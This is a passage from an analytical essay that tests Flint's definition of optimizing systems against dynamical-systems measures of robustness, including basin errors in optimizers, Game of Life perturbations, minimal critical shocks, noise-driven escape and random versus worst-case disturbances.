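Suryadevara, Casiulis and Martiniani (2024), in *The Basins of Attraction of Soft Sphere Packings Are Not Fractal*, found errors of this kind on a very large scale. They studied soft discs packed into a box, where each attractor is an arrangement from which no small movement lowers the energy. The basin of an arrangement is the set of starts that reach it by steepest descent, which always moves in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. Following that path accurately is slow, so most researchers had instead used standard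 optimizers such as FIRE, which adds momentum, and L-BFGS, which estimates how the landscape curves. Both take larger steps and reach a minimum sooner.

Suryadevara and colleagues compared the optimizers with CVODE, a program for solving differential equations, raising its precision until the outcomes stopped changing. They used 10,000 random starts for each number of discs. The optimizers' accuracy fell exponentially as the number of discs grew, and from about 64 discs onwards they practically never found the right basin. On a two-dimensional slice of the state space for 128 discs, neither optimizer found the right basin from any of 640,000 starts. Tests with a different kind of particle in three dimensions gave similar results, with high accuracy only for starts close to a minimum.

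These errors also made the basins look fractal. The boundaries on such slices had a dimension of about 1.3 when mapped with the optimizers but about 1.1 with CVODE, and the basins turned out to be smooth.

When the researchers measured the volumes of individual basins with the method of random walks and springs, the optimizers made the basins too large, by an amount that grew with the number of discs. The errors didn't cancel as they had in the two-well example. The measured basins were already bigger than average, because a random start is more likely to land in a big basin. Since the total volume is fixed, the optimizers must have made other basins too small. Suryadevara and colleagues say that these errors call into question earlier results on basin shape that relied on FIRE, including those of Martiniani and colleagues. The tests on cubes are unaffected, because checking whether a point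 is in a cube doesn't require an optimizer.

Whether these basins are wrong depends on which system one is measuring. The discs follow steepest descent, so the optimizers give the wrong basins for them. If one is measuring FIRE itself as the optimizing system, its basins are the sets of starting points from which FIRE reaches each minimum, and running FIRE is the right way to find them.

### Several measures from one set of runs

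Recording only which attractor a simulation reaches discards useful information. Morr and colleagues designed a two-stage algorithm that retains more of it, which they applied to models of ocean circulation, predator-prey dynamics, and the atmosphere.

The first stage finds the attractors. The algorithm divides the state space into a grid and follows trajectories from random starts. Once a trajectory has spent long enough returning to cells it has already visited, the algorithm records those cells as an attractor. The code that Morr and colleagues published for the predator–prey model uses 100 starts in this stage for each model setting.

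The second stage uses 100,000 starts for each setting. It simulates each one until it comes within a distance ε of a known attractor and records three things:

- which attractor it reached
- how long it took
- how far the start was from every attractor

The share of starts that reached an attractor gives its basin stability. The recorded times give the median convergence time, and the distances give an estimate of the minimal critical shock. Any other measure that depends only on these three records takes almost no extra computation.

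The basin-to-target score is one such measure, although Morr and colleagues don't calculate it. If the target set is everything within ε of the attractor, one can estimate its volume by counting the starts that were already that close. In the two-well system with ε = 0.01, about 50,000 of the 100,000 starts would be in the basin of 1 and about 500 in the target. The ratio is 100, which is the correct value, and the score of 6.64 bits has a standard error of about 0.06. With twenty copies of the system, counting would fail because no start would land in the target, but one can calculate the target's volume directly.

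The algorithm draws the starts uniformly and applies the probability distribution of disturbances afterwards, as a weight on each start, so one can try a different distribution without running new simulations. However, a narrow distribution gives most of the starts almost no weight. If disturbances to the two-well system have a standard deviation of 0.1 around the attractor, 100,000 uniform starts are worth only about 9,000 drawn from the distribution itself. For twenty copies of the system, the 100,000 starts would be practically worthless, and one would have to draw new ones from the right distribution.

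The formula for the standard error applies only to shares, so it does not contradict Morr and colleagues' warning that the number of starts needed to explore a state space grows exponentially with its dimension. Estimating the minimal critical shock requires finding the closest start that fails to return, and in many dimensions a random sample is unlikely to include any start near that point.

The first stage can also miss attractors. A start that goes to a missed attractor never comes within ε of a known one, unless it passes one on the way. If many starts in the second stage fail to reach any known attractor, that suggests the first stage missed at least one. But neither stage would detect an attractor like the swarmalator patterns, which a million random starts never reached.

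## Which perturbations a system tolerates

Flint's measure of robustness combines the number of dimensions along which a system tolerates perturbations with how large a perturbation it tolerates along each. Both depend on which variables we use to describe the system.

### Counting dimensions

Suppose Flint's self-driving car is in the middle of a straight road that is 10 metres wide and several kilometres long and runs north-east. If we describe the car's position by its distance along the road and its distance across it, the car tolerates a shift of a kilometre in the first variable and 5 metres in the second. If we use metres north and metres east instead, a shift of more than about 7 metres in either variable alone puts the car in a ditch. The first description therefore has one dimension with a tolerance of at least 100 metres, and the second has none.

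Without the threshold, we can count the independent directions in which the system recovers from a small enough displacement. This count doesn't depend on the coordinates, but for an attractor that draws in every state around it, it is just the number of variables in the model. The count is 1 for the two-well system and 20 for twenty copies of it, and it rises by one for every dummy variable that the system resets to zero.

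The count is more informative if some variables never recover. If someone flips a bit of critical code in the car's memory, nothing flips it back. In a model with two position variables and 1,000 bits of critical code, the car would tolerate changes in 2 of 1,002 variables. But that fraction depends mostly on how much of the code the modeller chose to list.

### Overwriting the square root of two

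Flint's first example of an optimizing system is a program that calculates √2 by looking for the minimum of (x² − 2)². It uses gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the estimate x downhill by an amount proportional to the slope. The slope here is 4x(x² − 2), so with a step size of 0.01 each step is

new x = x − 0.04x(x² − 2)

Flint says that one can overwrite the estimate at any point during the run, and the program will still end with exactly the same answer. He takes the basin to include every number that the variable can hold. A few trials show that this is too optimistic:

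| New value of x | Next two estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.16, 1.93 | √2 |
| −1 | −1.04, −1.08 | −√2 |
| 6 | −2.16, −1.93 | −√2 |
| 7 | −6.16, 2.70 | √2 |
| 10 | −29.2, 964 | grows without limit |

The function has a second minimum at −√2, with a ridge at 0 between the two, so an estimate of −1 descends to −√2 instead of √2. The larger numbers fail because the slope far from 0 is so steep that the program overshoots. Above √27, or about 5.20, a single step makes the estimate negative. Above √52, or about 7.21, each step lands farther from 0 than the last. Between √27 and √52, the estimate changes sign at least once before it settles, and narrower and narrower bands of values lead alternately to −√2 and √2. The program therefore tolerates a change to 7 but not to 6.

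One could defend Flint by counting both roots as targets, since both square to 2. Flint then reaches a target from −1 and 6, but not from 10. A smaller step size also helps, because with step size s the estimate grows without limit if it starts above √(2 + 1/(2s)), which is 22.4 for s = 0.001. But no fixed step size works for every number. With a step size of 0.01, about a quarter of the numbers in the 64-bit format lead to √2, a quarter lead to −√2, and half grow without limit.

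Flint seems to have inferred the program's tolerance from how gradient descent is supposed to work, although a few test runs would have shown the limits. But the tests need to cover a wide range. Trying only 2, 3, 4 and 5 would turn up no failures, and working outwards from √2 until the first failure would miss that 7 works.

The estimate is also only one of the numbers in the program's memory. Suppose the program has reached √2 and someone changes one number while leaving the rest alone. The program then stays within 0.01 of √2, or returns there, for these values:

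| Number changed | Usual value | Tolerated values |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.414 | 0 to 5.20, and some bands outside that range |
| Step size | 0.01 | 0 to 0.125 |
| Number whose root the program seeks | 2 | 1.972 to 2.028 |

The step size can be twelve times too large, but the number in the last row can be only 1.4% too large. If the step size exceeds 0.125, the estimate bounces around √2 instead of settling. If the step size becomes negative, the program climbs instead of descending, the same fault Flint imagines in the robot that carries its ball to the top of the valley.

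These ranges apply only to one change at a time. Overwriting the estimate with 3 is harmless, and so is raising the step size to 0.1, but doing both makes the estimate diverge, first to −5.4 and then to 53. Similarly, error-correcting computer memory can typically repair any one flipped bit in a block of data but not several at once, so testing one flipped bit at a time would not reveal the weakness. Flint's "magnitude along each dimension" describes how far the tolerated region extends along each axis, which can be very different from how far it extends when several dimensions change at once.

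### Whether tolerance is just the basin again

A reader who thought Flint's clause about perturbations redundant could say that much of this is still about basins, because overwriting the estimate with 6 is the same as starting at 6. That is correct for the estimate. In general, the two descriptions are equivalent under four conditions:

- The disturbance happens once.
- It changes only variables that are part of the modelled state.
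- The system's rule depends only on the current state, and is the same before and after.
- The system has as long as it needs to recover.

A system in state s tolerates a displacement d exactly when s + d is in the basin. The displacements it tolerates therefore depend on s. For example, the two-well system tolerates a much smaller push to the left at 0.1, on its way up, than at 1.

When a condition fails, even the whole basin may not be enough. If someone replaces Flint's ball with a cube, its position and velocity can stay the same, so no point in a space of positions and velocities represents the change. Changes to the rule are similar. Subtract a constant a from the rate in the two-well system, so that

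x' = x − x³ − a

The right-hand valley disappears when a reaches 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. If the original system runs ten times as fast, with x' = 10(x − x³), the basin is still (0, 2], but the valley doesn't disappear until a reaches 3.85. Two systems with identical basins and targets can therefore differ tenfold in how much of this disturbance they tolerate.

We could also treat a as part of the state, as a second variable that never changes by itself, so that each altered rule becomes another starting state. This works only if we also widen the target. If the target requires a = 0, the system fails after even the tiniest change of rule, because a never returns to 0. If the target is the bottom of the right-hand valley for whatever value a has, the tolerated changes form a basin in the plane of x and a. That basin also shows how the two kinds of disturbance interact. At a = 0.3, the bottom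 of the valley has moved from 1 to 0.79 and the ridge from 0 to 0.34, so the system is still in its valley but now tolerates a leftward push of only 0.45.

The objection is therefore right in principle if the state includes everything that anyone could change and the target allows for the changes that don't matter. But nobody can work out a car's basin in the space of all its atoms. Engineers have to choose which disturbances to test, so a list of what the car tolerates describes the part of the basin they have checked.

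### Perturbations from inside the world

If the state includes everything, nothing outside it can cause a disturbance. Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* deals with this by putting the disturbance into the starting state. In Conway's game, each cell of an infinite grid has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of them are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. Patterns and contexts are both states of the whole grid. Instantiating a pattern p in a context c replaces c's cells with p's inside a mask and leaves the rest of c unchanged. By default, the mask covers p's live cells and a border one cell wide. A pattern p is robust for a property P within a set of contexts C if, for every context in C, the grid that starts with p instantiated in that context has property P at some step.

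The basin for p and P is the largest C for which p is robust. Perturbations and starting states are therefore the same thing by definition, as the objecting reader wanted. Instantiation also makes it meaningful to ask what a pattern would do somewhere else. Without it, that question would have no meaning in a deterministic world with no built-in boundary between an agent and its surroundings.

For example, a glider that will hit p after 500 steps is a perturbation at step 500, but it is already somewhere in c at step 0. Krakovna and Kumar call this an embedded perturbation. They suspect that some outside changes have no embedded equivalent, and Gardens of Eden confirm this. These are grids that no earlier grid can produce, so somebody editing the grid by hand could create one at step 500, but no context could. According to *Problem*, a LifeWiki page about open questions, players knew from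 the start that the game had Gardens of Eden because of a theorem Edward Moore proved in 1962.

Krakovna and Kumar match four patterns to Flint's examples:

| Pattern | Behaviour | Flint's example | Optimizing system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block, a square of four live cells | Stays as it is, but breaks easily | Bottle cap | No |
| Glider | Travels diagonally, and doesn't return to its course after a deflection | Satellite | No |
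| Eater | Destroys arriving gliders and is left alone on the grid | Ball in a valley | Yes |
| Mobile eater (hypothetical) | Would move around looking for patterns to consume | Ball in a valley with a robot | Yes |

A reader objected that the eater can handle only gliders, and only along one particular diagonal, after an earlier version of the article said it could destroy any travelling pattern. Another reader mentioned a larger design, Eater 2, that can eat gliders along four adjacent lanes, which gives a rough idea of how narrow these tolerances are.

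The definition only requires the grid to enter P, which is too weak for some purposes. If P is "there is a block here", a block achieves P at step 0 in every context, even if a glider destroys the block at step 5. Measuring how well a pattern survives requires the stricter version, in which the grid has to stay in P.

They also suspect a conflict between robustness and retargetability, Flint's term for how easily a small change can give a system a different target. People have built working computers out of Life patterns. Changing such a computer's input changes its result, which makes it easy to retarget but not robust to any context that alters its input. The square-root program has the same property. Replacing the 2 in its memory with a 3 makes it an equally good program for √3, but the 2 is also the number whose changes it tolerates least.

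### Flipping one cell

Conway's Game of Life is convenient for measuring tolerance because it has a natural smallest disturbance, flipping one cell between dead and alive. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, let a pattern settle, flip one cell, let the pattern settle again, and record the result. On an infinite grid, 28 different flips turn a block into something else. Among the nine most common patterns, the number of such flips ranges from 25 for the tub and the blinker to 52 for the pond.

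They also used small grids with opposite edges joined, so that a glider leaving on one side comes back on the other. On a 6-by-6 grid of this kind, a block has 36 possible flips:

- 16 leave the grid empty
- 8 produce a beehive, a stable pattern of six cells
- 4 produce a boat, a stable pattern of five cells
- 8 leave the block as it was

Four of those last eight flips kill one of the block's cells. The dead cell then has three live neighbours, so it comes back to life at the next step. The other four flips are too far away to affect the block. The block can therefore repair any one of its own cells, but it never recovers from a single extra live cell beside it.

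On a 10-by-10 grid, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found 513,875 patterns reachable from a block by successive flips. On average, a pattern absorbs only about 7 of the 100 possible flips, and about 22 empty the grid. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) tried various perturbations on many self-maintaining patterns and also found that resilience is rare, though some structural features improve it.

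One reader of Krakovna and Kumar's article called it an open problem whether any non-empty pattern recovers from every possible single flip. (The empty grid does, since a lone cell always dies.) Vidunas and Vaicekauskas look for something slightly more general, an "immortal" set of patterns that single flips can turn only into each other. Flint's tree is similar, since it may grow different branches after someone prunes it but still ends up full-grown. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas found no immortal set among the patterns they could reach from a block on grids up to 10 by 10, and in March 2025 they called the question the foremost challenge of their version of the game. Nobody seems to have announced a solution since.

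The failure on small grids is weak evidence about an infinite grid, because a self-repairing pattern would probably need far more than 100 cells. The reader sketched a possible design for the related problem of surviving any single glider. A wall around the pattern would collapse in the same way wherever a glider hit it, triggering machinery inside to rebuild the wall. The hard part would be making the debris always the same. Even then, the repairs would be so slow that a second glider a million steps later might still destroy the pattern.

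*Problem* still lists as open whether there is a pattern that can survive any single glider. It also lists a harder question that Conway posed in 1972, whether there is a pattern whose central cell never changes, whatever surrounds the pattern.

PK22 (2025), in *Unproven conjectures*, a discussion on a forum for Life enthusiasts, used a script to show that one or two gliders can destroy any strict still life of up to 21 cells. (A still life is a pattern that doesn't change, and a strict one is roughly one that doesn't split into separately stable parts.) PK22 also proposed an 80-cell pattern that seemed nearly indestructible, but about a month later another member found two gliders that destroy it. The script can prove that a pattern is fragile by finding one attack that destroys it, but a pattern may still be fragile if the script finds none.

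Tolerance also depends on the world's rule. *Computation with competing patterns in Life-like automaton* (2011) examines a variant of Life in which a dead cell comes alive with exactly two live neighbours and a live cell survives with two to five. This variant has a 6-by-6 still life that no perturbation, including a collision with a glider, can destroy. Presumably this covers only disturbances that arrive from outside, since erasing all of its cells would destroy it.

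### How large a set of contexts is

Krakovna and Kumar regard a pattern as more of an optimizing system if C is larger and P is smaller. Besides counting and description length, their options for measuring a set's size include the average number of live cells in its patterns and the average size of the smallest rectangle around those cells.

Counting the contexts each pattern tolerates can't show that an eater tolerates more than a block does. A lone live cell in an empty area dies at the next step, so a block tolerates every context that contains only lone cells far away from it and from each other. There are infinitely many of these contexts, as many as there are contexts with gliders heading for an eater. For a similar reason, Krakovna and Kumar withdrew an earlier claim that the empty grid is an optimizing system. The empty grid recovers if someone adds a few cells that can't survive,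 but so does the empty area around any finite pattern.

Restricting the count to a finite area gives finite numbers, but they depend on the area. The block tolerates 8 of 36 single flips in a 6-by-6 area, or 22%. In a 100-by-100 area of the infinite grid, it tolerates 9,972 of 10,000, or 99.7%.

Another reader suggested treating a far-off cell that dies without touching the pattern as a separate optimizing system. If we therefore count only the flips that interact with the block, 28 are harmful and the block repairs the other 4. The block's tolerance is then 4 in 32, or 12.5%, however large the grid is.

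This seems much closer to what people mean by robustness, and it is easy to calculate for single flips. It is harder for whole contexts, because something far away can interfere after a very long time. Since Life can run any computer program, a context can contain a machine that sends a glider towards the block only if its program eventually halts. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, so none can determine which contexts to count.

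## Random and worst-case perturbations

A random single-cell flip that interacts with a block in the Game of Life does no lasting harm one time in eight, but an adversary who knows the pattern can always ruin it with one flip. How much the block tolerates therefore depends on how the perturbation is chosen. Dynamical systems researchers use the return probability to measure tolerance of random perturbations and the minimal critical shock to measure tolerance of the worst one.

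### Two measures of a kick

A kick is a single sudden displacement of the state. The return probability is the probability that the system returns to its attractor after a kick of a given size in a random direction. This is basin stability restricted to kicks of one size. The minimal critical shock is the size of the smallest kick, in any direction, that prevents return.

In the two-well system, suppose x is at 1 and the same rule holds beyond 2, so x always returns from a kick to the right. The return probability is then 1 for kicks shorter than 1 and one half for longer kicks, because half of the longer kicks go left and cross the ridge. The minimal critical shock is 1, the size at which the return probability first drops.

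Calculating the return probability requires a probability distribution over kicks, while calculating the minimal critical shock requires a measure of distance and a decision about which kicks are possible. Morr and colleagues consider only states that a kick has some chance of producing, and set the minimal critical shock to infinity if the system returns from all of them. They use straight-line distance, but suggest weighting the variables if they are of different kinds.

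The choice of distance measure can greatly change the result. Suppose 100 variables are all at 1, and the system leaves its basin only if their average falls to 0. The shortest way out is to move every variable by 1, a straight-line distance of √100, or 10. If distance instead means the largest change to any one variable, the minimal critical shock is 1, and the system looks as fragile as a single two-well system. *Minimal fatal shocks in multistable complex networks* (Halekotte and Feudel, 2020) describes this choice as a matter of interpretation as well as technique.

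### One hundred copies

If 100 independent copies of the two-well system are all at 1, as the target requires, moving one copy from 1 to 0 is enough to prevent a return to the target. The minimal critical shock is therefore 1, the same as for a single copy.

Random kicks have to be much longer. Shift every copy by its own normally distributed amount, with standard deviation s. The squares of the 100 shifts add up to about 100s², so a typical kick has length 10s. For a typical length of 2, s is 0.2, and a copy crosses the ridge only if its shift is more than five standard deviations to the left. The probability of that is about 2.9 in 10 million, so with 100 copies about 3 kicks in 100,000 prevent return. The share rises to about 4% at a typical length of 3 and about half at 4.1. (If every kick is exactly 2 long, the share is only about 5 in a million, because this rules out the occasional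 longer kick.)

The general case is a flat boundary at distance r from the attractor, in a space of d dimensions. Only the part of the kick that points straight at the boundary makes any difference:

1. In a random kick of typical length L, the part that points in any given direction has a standard deviation of L/√d.
2. The kick crosses the boundary if the part pointing at it exceeds r, which is r√d/L standard deviations.
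3. Crossing is therefore rare until L is about r√d. At that length, r is one standard deviation, and about one kick in six crosses.

| Typical length of a random kick | 100 copies | One flat boundary at distance 1, in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 in 10 million |
| 3 | 4% | 0.04% |
| 4.1 | about half | 0.7% |
| 10 | practically all | 16% |

The copies fail sooner because they have 100 flat boundaries, one for each copy, and a kick needs to cross only one of them. The gap between the minimal critical shock and a typical random kick that prevents return still widens as the number of copies grows. With 10,000 copies, the minimal critical shock is still 1, but a random kick must have a length of about 26 to have an even chance of preventing return. A gap can also exist when the boundaries aren't flat. In Groisman's ring of 83 oscillators, whose basins have tentacles, a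 line in a random direction first leaves the basin at about three times the distance to the nearest edge.

Image classifiers have a similar gap between random and worst-case perturbations. Flint doesn't count a network that identifies faces as an optimizing system, but a classifier divides the space of images into regions, and altering an image is like perturbing a system's state. In 2016 Alhussein Fawzi, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and Pascal Frossard showed that if the boundary of a region is nearly flat, random noise has to be about √d times as large as the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer in order to alter it too, where d is the count of numbers that make up the image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so the factor is about 55. On a standard collection of such images, ordinary classifiers are nearly always right, but they are almost never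 right if an attacker may change each number by up to 3% of its range. Training against attacks helps, and in 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported a classifier that was right 74% of the time under attacks of this size.

### Searching for the worst kick

A random sample can't underestimate the minimal critical shock, because no harmful kick in the sample is shorter than the shortest one that exists, but in many dimensions it will overestimate it badly. Of 100,000 random kicks of typical length 2 to the hundred copies, about three will prevent return, and those will be about 2.2 long. Each combines a shift of just over 1 in one copy, which is enough to prevent return, with small, harmless shifts in the other 99. Spreading the starts evenly over the whole state space, as the algorithm of Morr and colleagues does, gives a worse overestimate. With 100,000 starts, practically all would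 fail to return, but the closest would be about 11 from the attractor.

Klinshov, Nekorkin and Kurths (2015), in *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems*, worked out how quickly the chance of a harmful kick vanishes near the minimal critical shock, which they call the stability threshold. Picture all kicks of length q as a sphere around the attractor. If q is slightly above the threshold r, a small cap of the sphere sticks out of the basin. The width of the cap is proportional to √(q − r), so in N dimensions its area is proportional to

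(q − r)^((N−1)/2)

With 100 dimensions the exponent is 49.5, so halving the excess q − r makes a harmful kick about 800 trillion times less likely. For the hundred copies, only about one in 10³⁷ random kicks of length exactly 1.1 prevents the system from returning.

Simulations of a network agreed with this estimate. The network recovered from every kick of length 0.8 once the coupling between its nodes exceeded about 0.26. On a linear scale, basin stability seemed to reach 1 at a much weaker coupling, because the remaining failures were visible only on a logarithmic scale.

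Their alternative to sampling is a search:

1. Move away from the attractor in some direction until the state leaves the basin, and locate the boundary precisely by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.
2. Approximate the boundary at that point by a flat plane.
3. Find the point of the plane closest to the attractor, and step towards it along the boundary.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the distance stops shrinking.

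For the hundred copies, a random direction typically reaches the boundary at a distance of about 4. The boundary there is flat, so one full step leads to the point at distance 1. Measuring its tilt takes a short search in each dimension, so the whole procedure might need a couple of thousand simulations.

The search requires a smooth boundary and finds only the closest point in its own neighbourhood, so Klinshov and colleagues run it from many starting points. When they change a setting of the system slightly, they start from any closest points they already know for the previous setting, which made the search about five times faster for a pendulum. For a network, they begin with the nodes unconnected, so that each can be examined separately, and gradually strengthen the connections.

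Halekotte and Feudel search without calculating a tangent plane. They draw random kicks from a shrinking region until they find a fairly short one that prevents the system from returning to its original state. They then alternate between turning the kick, without changing its length, to the direction in which the disturbance grows most over a fixed time, and shortening it a little. They too repeat the whole search many times and keep the shortest result.

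Like sampling, both methods yield only an upper limit on the minimal critical shock. If a search finds a harmful shock of length 1, the system is no more robust than that, but the search may have missed a shorter one, and ruling that out takes a proof.

The searches also show where a system is weak. Halekotte and Feudel applied theirs to models of 59 real networks of plants and their pollinators, and counted a kick as harmful if it made some species die out. In a network from Jamaica, the shortest harmful kick shrinks the populations of the species in a small branch at the edge and slightly increases those of the other species, which compete with them. All ten species in the branch then die out. A disaster that only killed plants and insects could not produce this kick, because part of the damage comes from helping the competitors.

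The direction in which the smallest kick can push a system out of its basin may differ from the direction in which random kicks are most likely to do so. Klinshov and colleagues studied a pendulum with friction and a constant turning force P, which can either hang still at an angle or keep rotating. The smallest kick that sets it rotating is in the direction of the force when P is below about 0.15, and against the force when P is higher. Yet at every P they tried, random kicks in the direction of the force were more likely to set it rotating. They conclude that basin stability fails to detect the more dangerous direction. That seems too harsh, since someone who expected random kicks of the sizes they tested would be right to worry more about kicks in the direction of the force.

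### Steady pushes, repeated kicks and noise

The minimal critical shock assumes that the system has time to recover undisturbed. If the pushing continues, the strength of the pull back towards the attractor matters as well as the distance to the ridge. In the two-well system, a steady leftward push is the change of rule that removes the right-hand valley at 0.385. That value is the maximum strength of the pull back, which occurs at x = 0.577. A push that stays below 0.385 can't move x past that point, however long it lasts or however it varies. A push of 0.5 dislodges the system only if it lasts about five time units, because x returns to 1 if the push stops before x reaches the ridge.

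Ecologists have measured this resistance under several names, including "intensity of attraction". Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, notes that the steep part of a basin that blocks escape can be anywhere between the attractor and the boundary. Someone who measured the pull only near 1, or only near the ridge, could miss where it is strongest.

Repeated kicks fall between a single kick and a steady push. A single leftward kick of 0.5 from x = 1 is harmless. If the kick repeats every time unit, however, x recovers only to 0.84 before the second kick, 0.70 before the third and 0.49 before the fourth, which takes it over the ridge. Kicks of this size never dislodge x if they are more than about 1.44 time units apart. Flow-kick resilience describes which combinations of kick size and spacing a system withstands.

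*Bounding the first exit from the basin* (Schultz, Hellmann and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a pendulum that recovers from any one kick of limited size, so its basin stability is 1, but leaves the basin after a quick series of the same kicks. The paper defines an "independence time", after which the system is probably so close to its attractor that the last kick no longer affects the outcome of the next. If the kicks are at least that far apart, the probability of surviving n of them is at least (β − δ − ε)ⁿ, where β is the basin stability and δ and ε are small tolerances in the definition of the independence time. With β = 0.99 and both tolerances at 0.001, the chance of surviving 100 kicks is at least about 30%.

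Gaussian noise is a continual series of tiny random kicks. In a short time t, noise of strength σ shifts x by a random amount with variance σ²t. These shifts have no upper limit, so noise of any strength eventually pushes the system into the other valley. A formula that the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived in 1940 gives the average wait when the noise is weak:

mean time ≈ (2π/√(c₁c₂)) × exp(2h/σ²)

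Here h is the height of the ridge above the valley floor, and c₁ and c₂ measure how sharply the landscape curves at the floor and at the ridge. For the two-well system, the height at x is x⁴/4 − x²/2, so h is 1/4, c₁ is 2 and c₂ is 1. The mean time is therefore about 4.4 × exp(0.5/σ²). This is about 1,150 time units for σ = 0.3, 1.2 million for σ = 0.2 and 2 × 10²² for σ = 0.1. Noise of any strength will eventually push the system over the ridge, but at σ = 0.1 this takes too long to observe in practice.

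Noise and the worst-case push are closely connected. Define the energy of a push as its squared strength, added up over time. The lowest-energy push that moves x from 1 to the ridge is twice as strong as the pull back at every point, so that x climbs as fast as it would otherwise slide down. Its energy is 4h, which is 1 for the two-well system. The chance that noise closely resembles a particular push falls off as exp(−energy/2σ²), or exp(−0.5/σ²) for the lowest-energy push, which gives the exponent in the mean time. When weak noise does dislodge the system, it has therefore usually acted much like the lowest-energy push.

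Krakovská and colleagues' indicators for disturbances that vary over time include intensity of attraction, expected escape times, flow-kick resilience, and stochastic and deterministic invariability. The two invariability indicators measure how little a linear system moves in response to such disturbances. In a linear system, the pull back is proportional to the displacement, which is approximately true of many systems close to an attractor. Stochastic invariability is based on the largest variance that noise of a given strength can cause, and deterministic invariability on the largest swing that a rhythmic push can cause. If there is only one variable, both equal the rate at which small displacements die out, which is 2 for the two-well system near 1. Neither depends on the ridge, since a linear system doesn't have one.

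### Knowledge, timing and budget

An adversary may be much more effective than chance because of what they know. Someone who knows that the hundred copies are separate and where the ridge is needs a kick of length 1. Someone who knows that the copies are separate, but not the direction of the ridge, can pick one copy and guess, and a kick barely longer than 1 then works half the time. Someone who knows neither must kick at random, and needs a length of about 4.1 to succeed half the time. *Resilience of networks of multi-stable chaotic systems to targetted attacks* (2019) makes a similar comparison for networks of chaotic oscillators. Kicks aimed at a small region inside another basin always put the oscillator in that basin, while kicks spread over a large region do so only some of the time.

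The size of a single kick that a system can tolerate depends on when the kick comes. The two-well system can tolerate larger kicks once it has settled at 1 than while it is still moving up to it. A cyclic attractor may pass closer to the basin boundary at some moments than at others, so the shortest kick that can push the system out of the basin does so only at the right point in the cycle.

The effect of a lasting disturbance depends partly on its rhythm. In the Duffing oscillator with friction 0.2, a weak steady push of strength F moves the mass by F/2 when it is near the equilibrium at 1. A push of the same strength that alternates in time with the mass's own swing, about once every 4.4 time units, builds up a swing of about 3.5F on either side, which is seven times as far. Testing only steady pushes would miss this effect.

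The adversary may also want only to delay the system. Klinshov, Kirillov and colleagues (2018), in *Interval stability for complex systems*, define the smallest kick that keeps a system from returning to within a stated distance of its attractor before a deadline. If the two-well system must return to within 0.01 of 1 by three time units after the kick, a leftward kick of about 0.67 is enough to make it late. The kick must be about 0.95 if the deadline is five time units, and 1 if there is no deadline.

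An adversary's budget can also limit the number of parts disturbed. In *Multi-node basin stability in complex dynamical networks*, Mitra, Choudhary and colleagues (2016) ask how many nodes of a network someone must disturb at once before the network's chance of returning drops significantly. For the hundred copies, the answer is one. If the target required only 90 of the copies to be in the right-hand valley, an adversary would have to move 11 of them, which takes a kick of length √11, or about 3.3. Random kicks of typical length 4.1 would then knock the system out of the target less than once in a billion tries, compared with half the time before. Allowing ten copies to be outside the valley therefore improves the worst case about threefold and the random case far more.

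The length of a perturbation, or the number of nodes it affects, does not necessarily measure how hard it is for an adversary to cause. Meyer distinguishes between the ability to recover from a displacement and what she calls resistance, which is how hard the displacement is to cause. For example, warming a liquid by ten degrees takes more heat if its heat capacity is high, although the displacement is the same. A fair budget for the adversary would therefore count the heat, which requires a model of how disturbances act on the system as well as a model of the system.

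A reader of Flint's essay recalled that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had already distinguished random, adversarial and other perturbations, and considered a system more of an agent if it could withstand more kinds. The reader thought this might be in Dennett's book *The Intentional Stance*. The book's second chapter is Dennett (1981), *True Believers*, which he considered the flagship expression of his position, according to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. That essay doesn't grade agents this way or discuss adversarial perturbations as a separate kind.

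Dennett writes that patterns in human affairs absorb disturbances "that might as well be considered random". If somebody says they will be home within the hour with a bottle of wine, they will probably arrive with it, whatever the traffic is like. He contrasts this with fatalists, who believe in patterns that come true however much the victims scheme against them, and says they are wrong. This contrast is close to the difference between random and worst-case perturbations, but he uses it to describe how predictable people are. He may have proposed the grading elsewhere.

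### Which test better reflects strength of optimization

The best reason to test with random perturbations is that most disturbances don't come from anyone looking for a weak point. In *Keep the bees off the trees*, Halekotte, Vanselow and Feudel (2024) think it unlikely that catastrophes "somehow follow an optimization procedure". They returned to networks of plants and pollinators, reduced every species by a random amount, and counted how often each pollinator died out. This allowed them to rank all the pollinators by vulnerability, whereas their earlier search for the worst perturbation had identified only a few very vulnerable species. Both studies found that specialised species at the edge of the network were especially vulnerable, so in this case the worst-case search was less informative but not misleading.

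The minimal critical shock also depends on a single point of the boundary. If we add a variable that fails after a displacement of 0.01, the minimal critical shock drops to 0.01, no matter how well the rest of the system recovers. Flint's robot has this problem. If a flipped bit counts as a small kick, the ball scores higher without the robot, but Flint ranks it higher with the robot. To get his ranking, we have to give flipped bits a low probability or allow perturbations only to the ball and the valley.

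However, the usefulness of a return probability depends on the distribution of perturbations used to calculate it. Klinshov and colleagues (2015) compare their threshold to the bullet energy that a bulletproof vest is guaranteed to stop. An average over shots in random directions would not satisfy a buyer, because most of those shots miss. In many dimensions, most random kicks similarly miss the directions in which a system is vulnerable. The hundred copies return from 99.997% of random kicks of typical length 2, even though a deliberately chosen kick half as long can prevent them from returning.

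The worst case matters most when another optimizing system is working towards a different target. A chess program's opponent searches for the most damaging replies, so the program's results against random moves reveal little about its strength. But the opponent is limited to legal moves and doesn't know everything about the program, so playing against it is a less severe test than the minimal critical shock, which assumes an adversary with complete knowledge.

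A reviewer of *The ground of optimization* argues instead that an agent must be able to steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. This standard requires a variety of environments, but it doesn't specify whether to score the agent by its average result or its worst. One definition of intelligence the reviewer cites, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, averages results across environments and gives simpler ones more weight.

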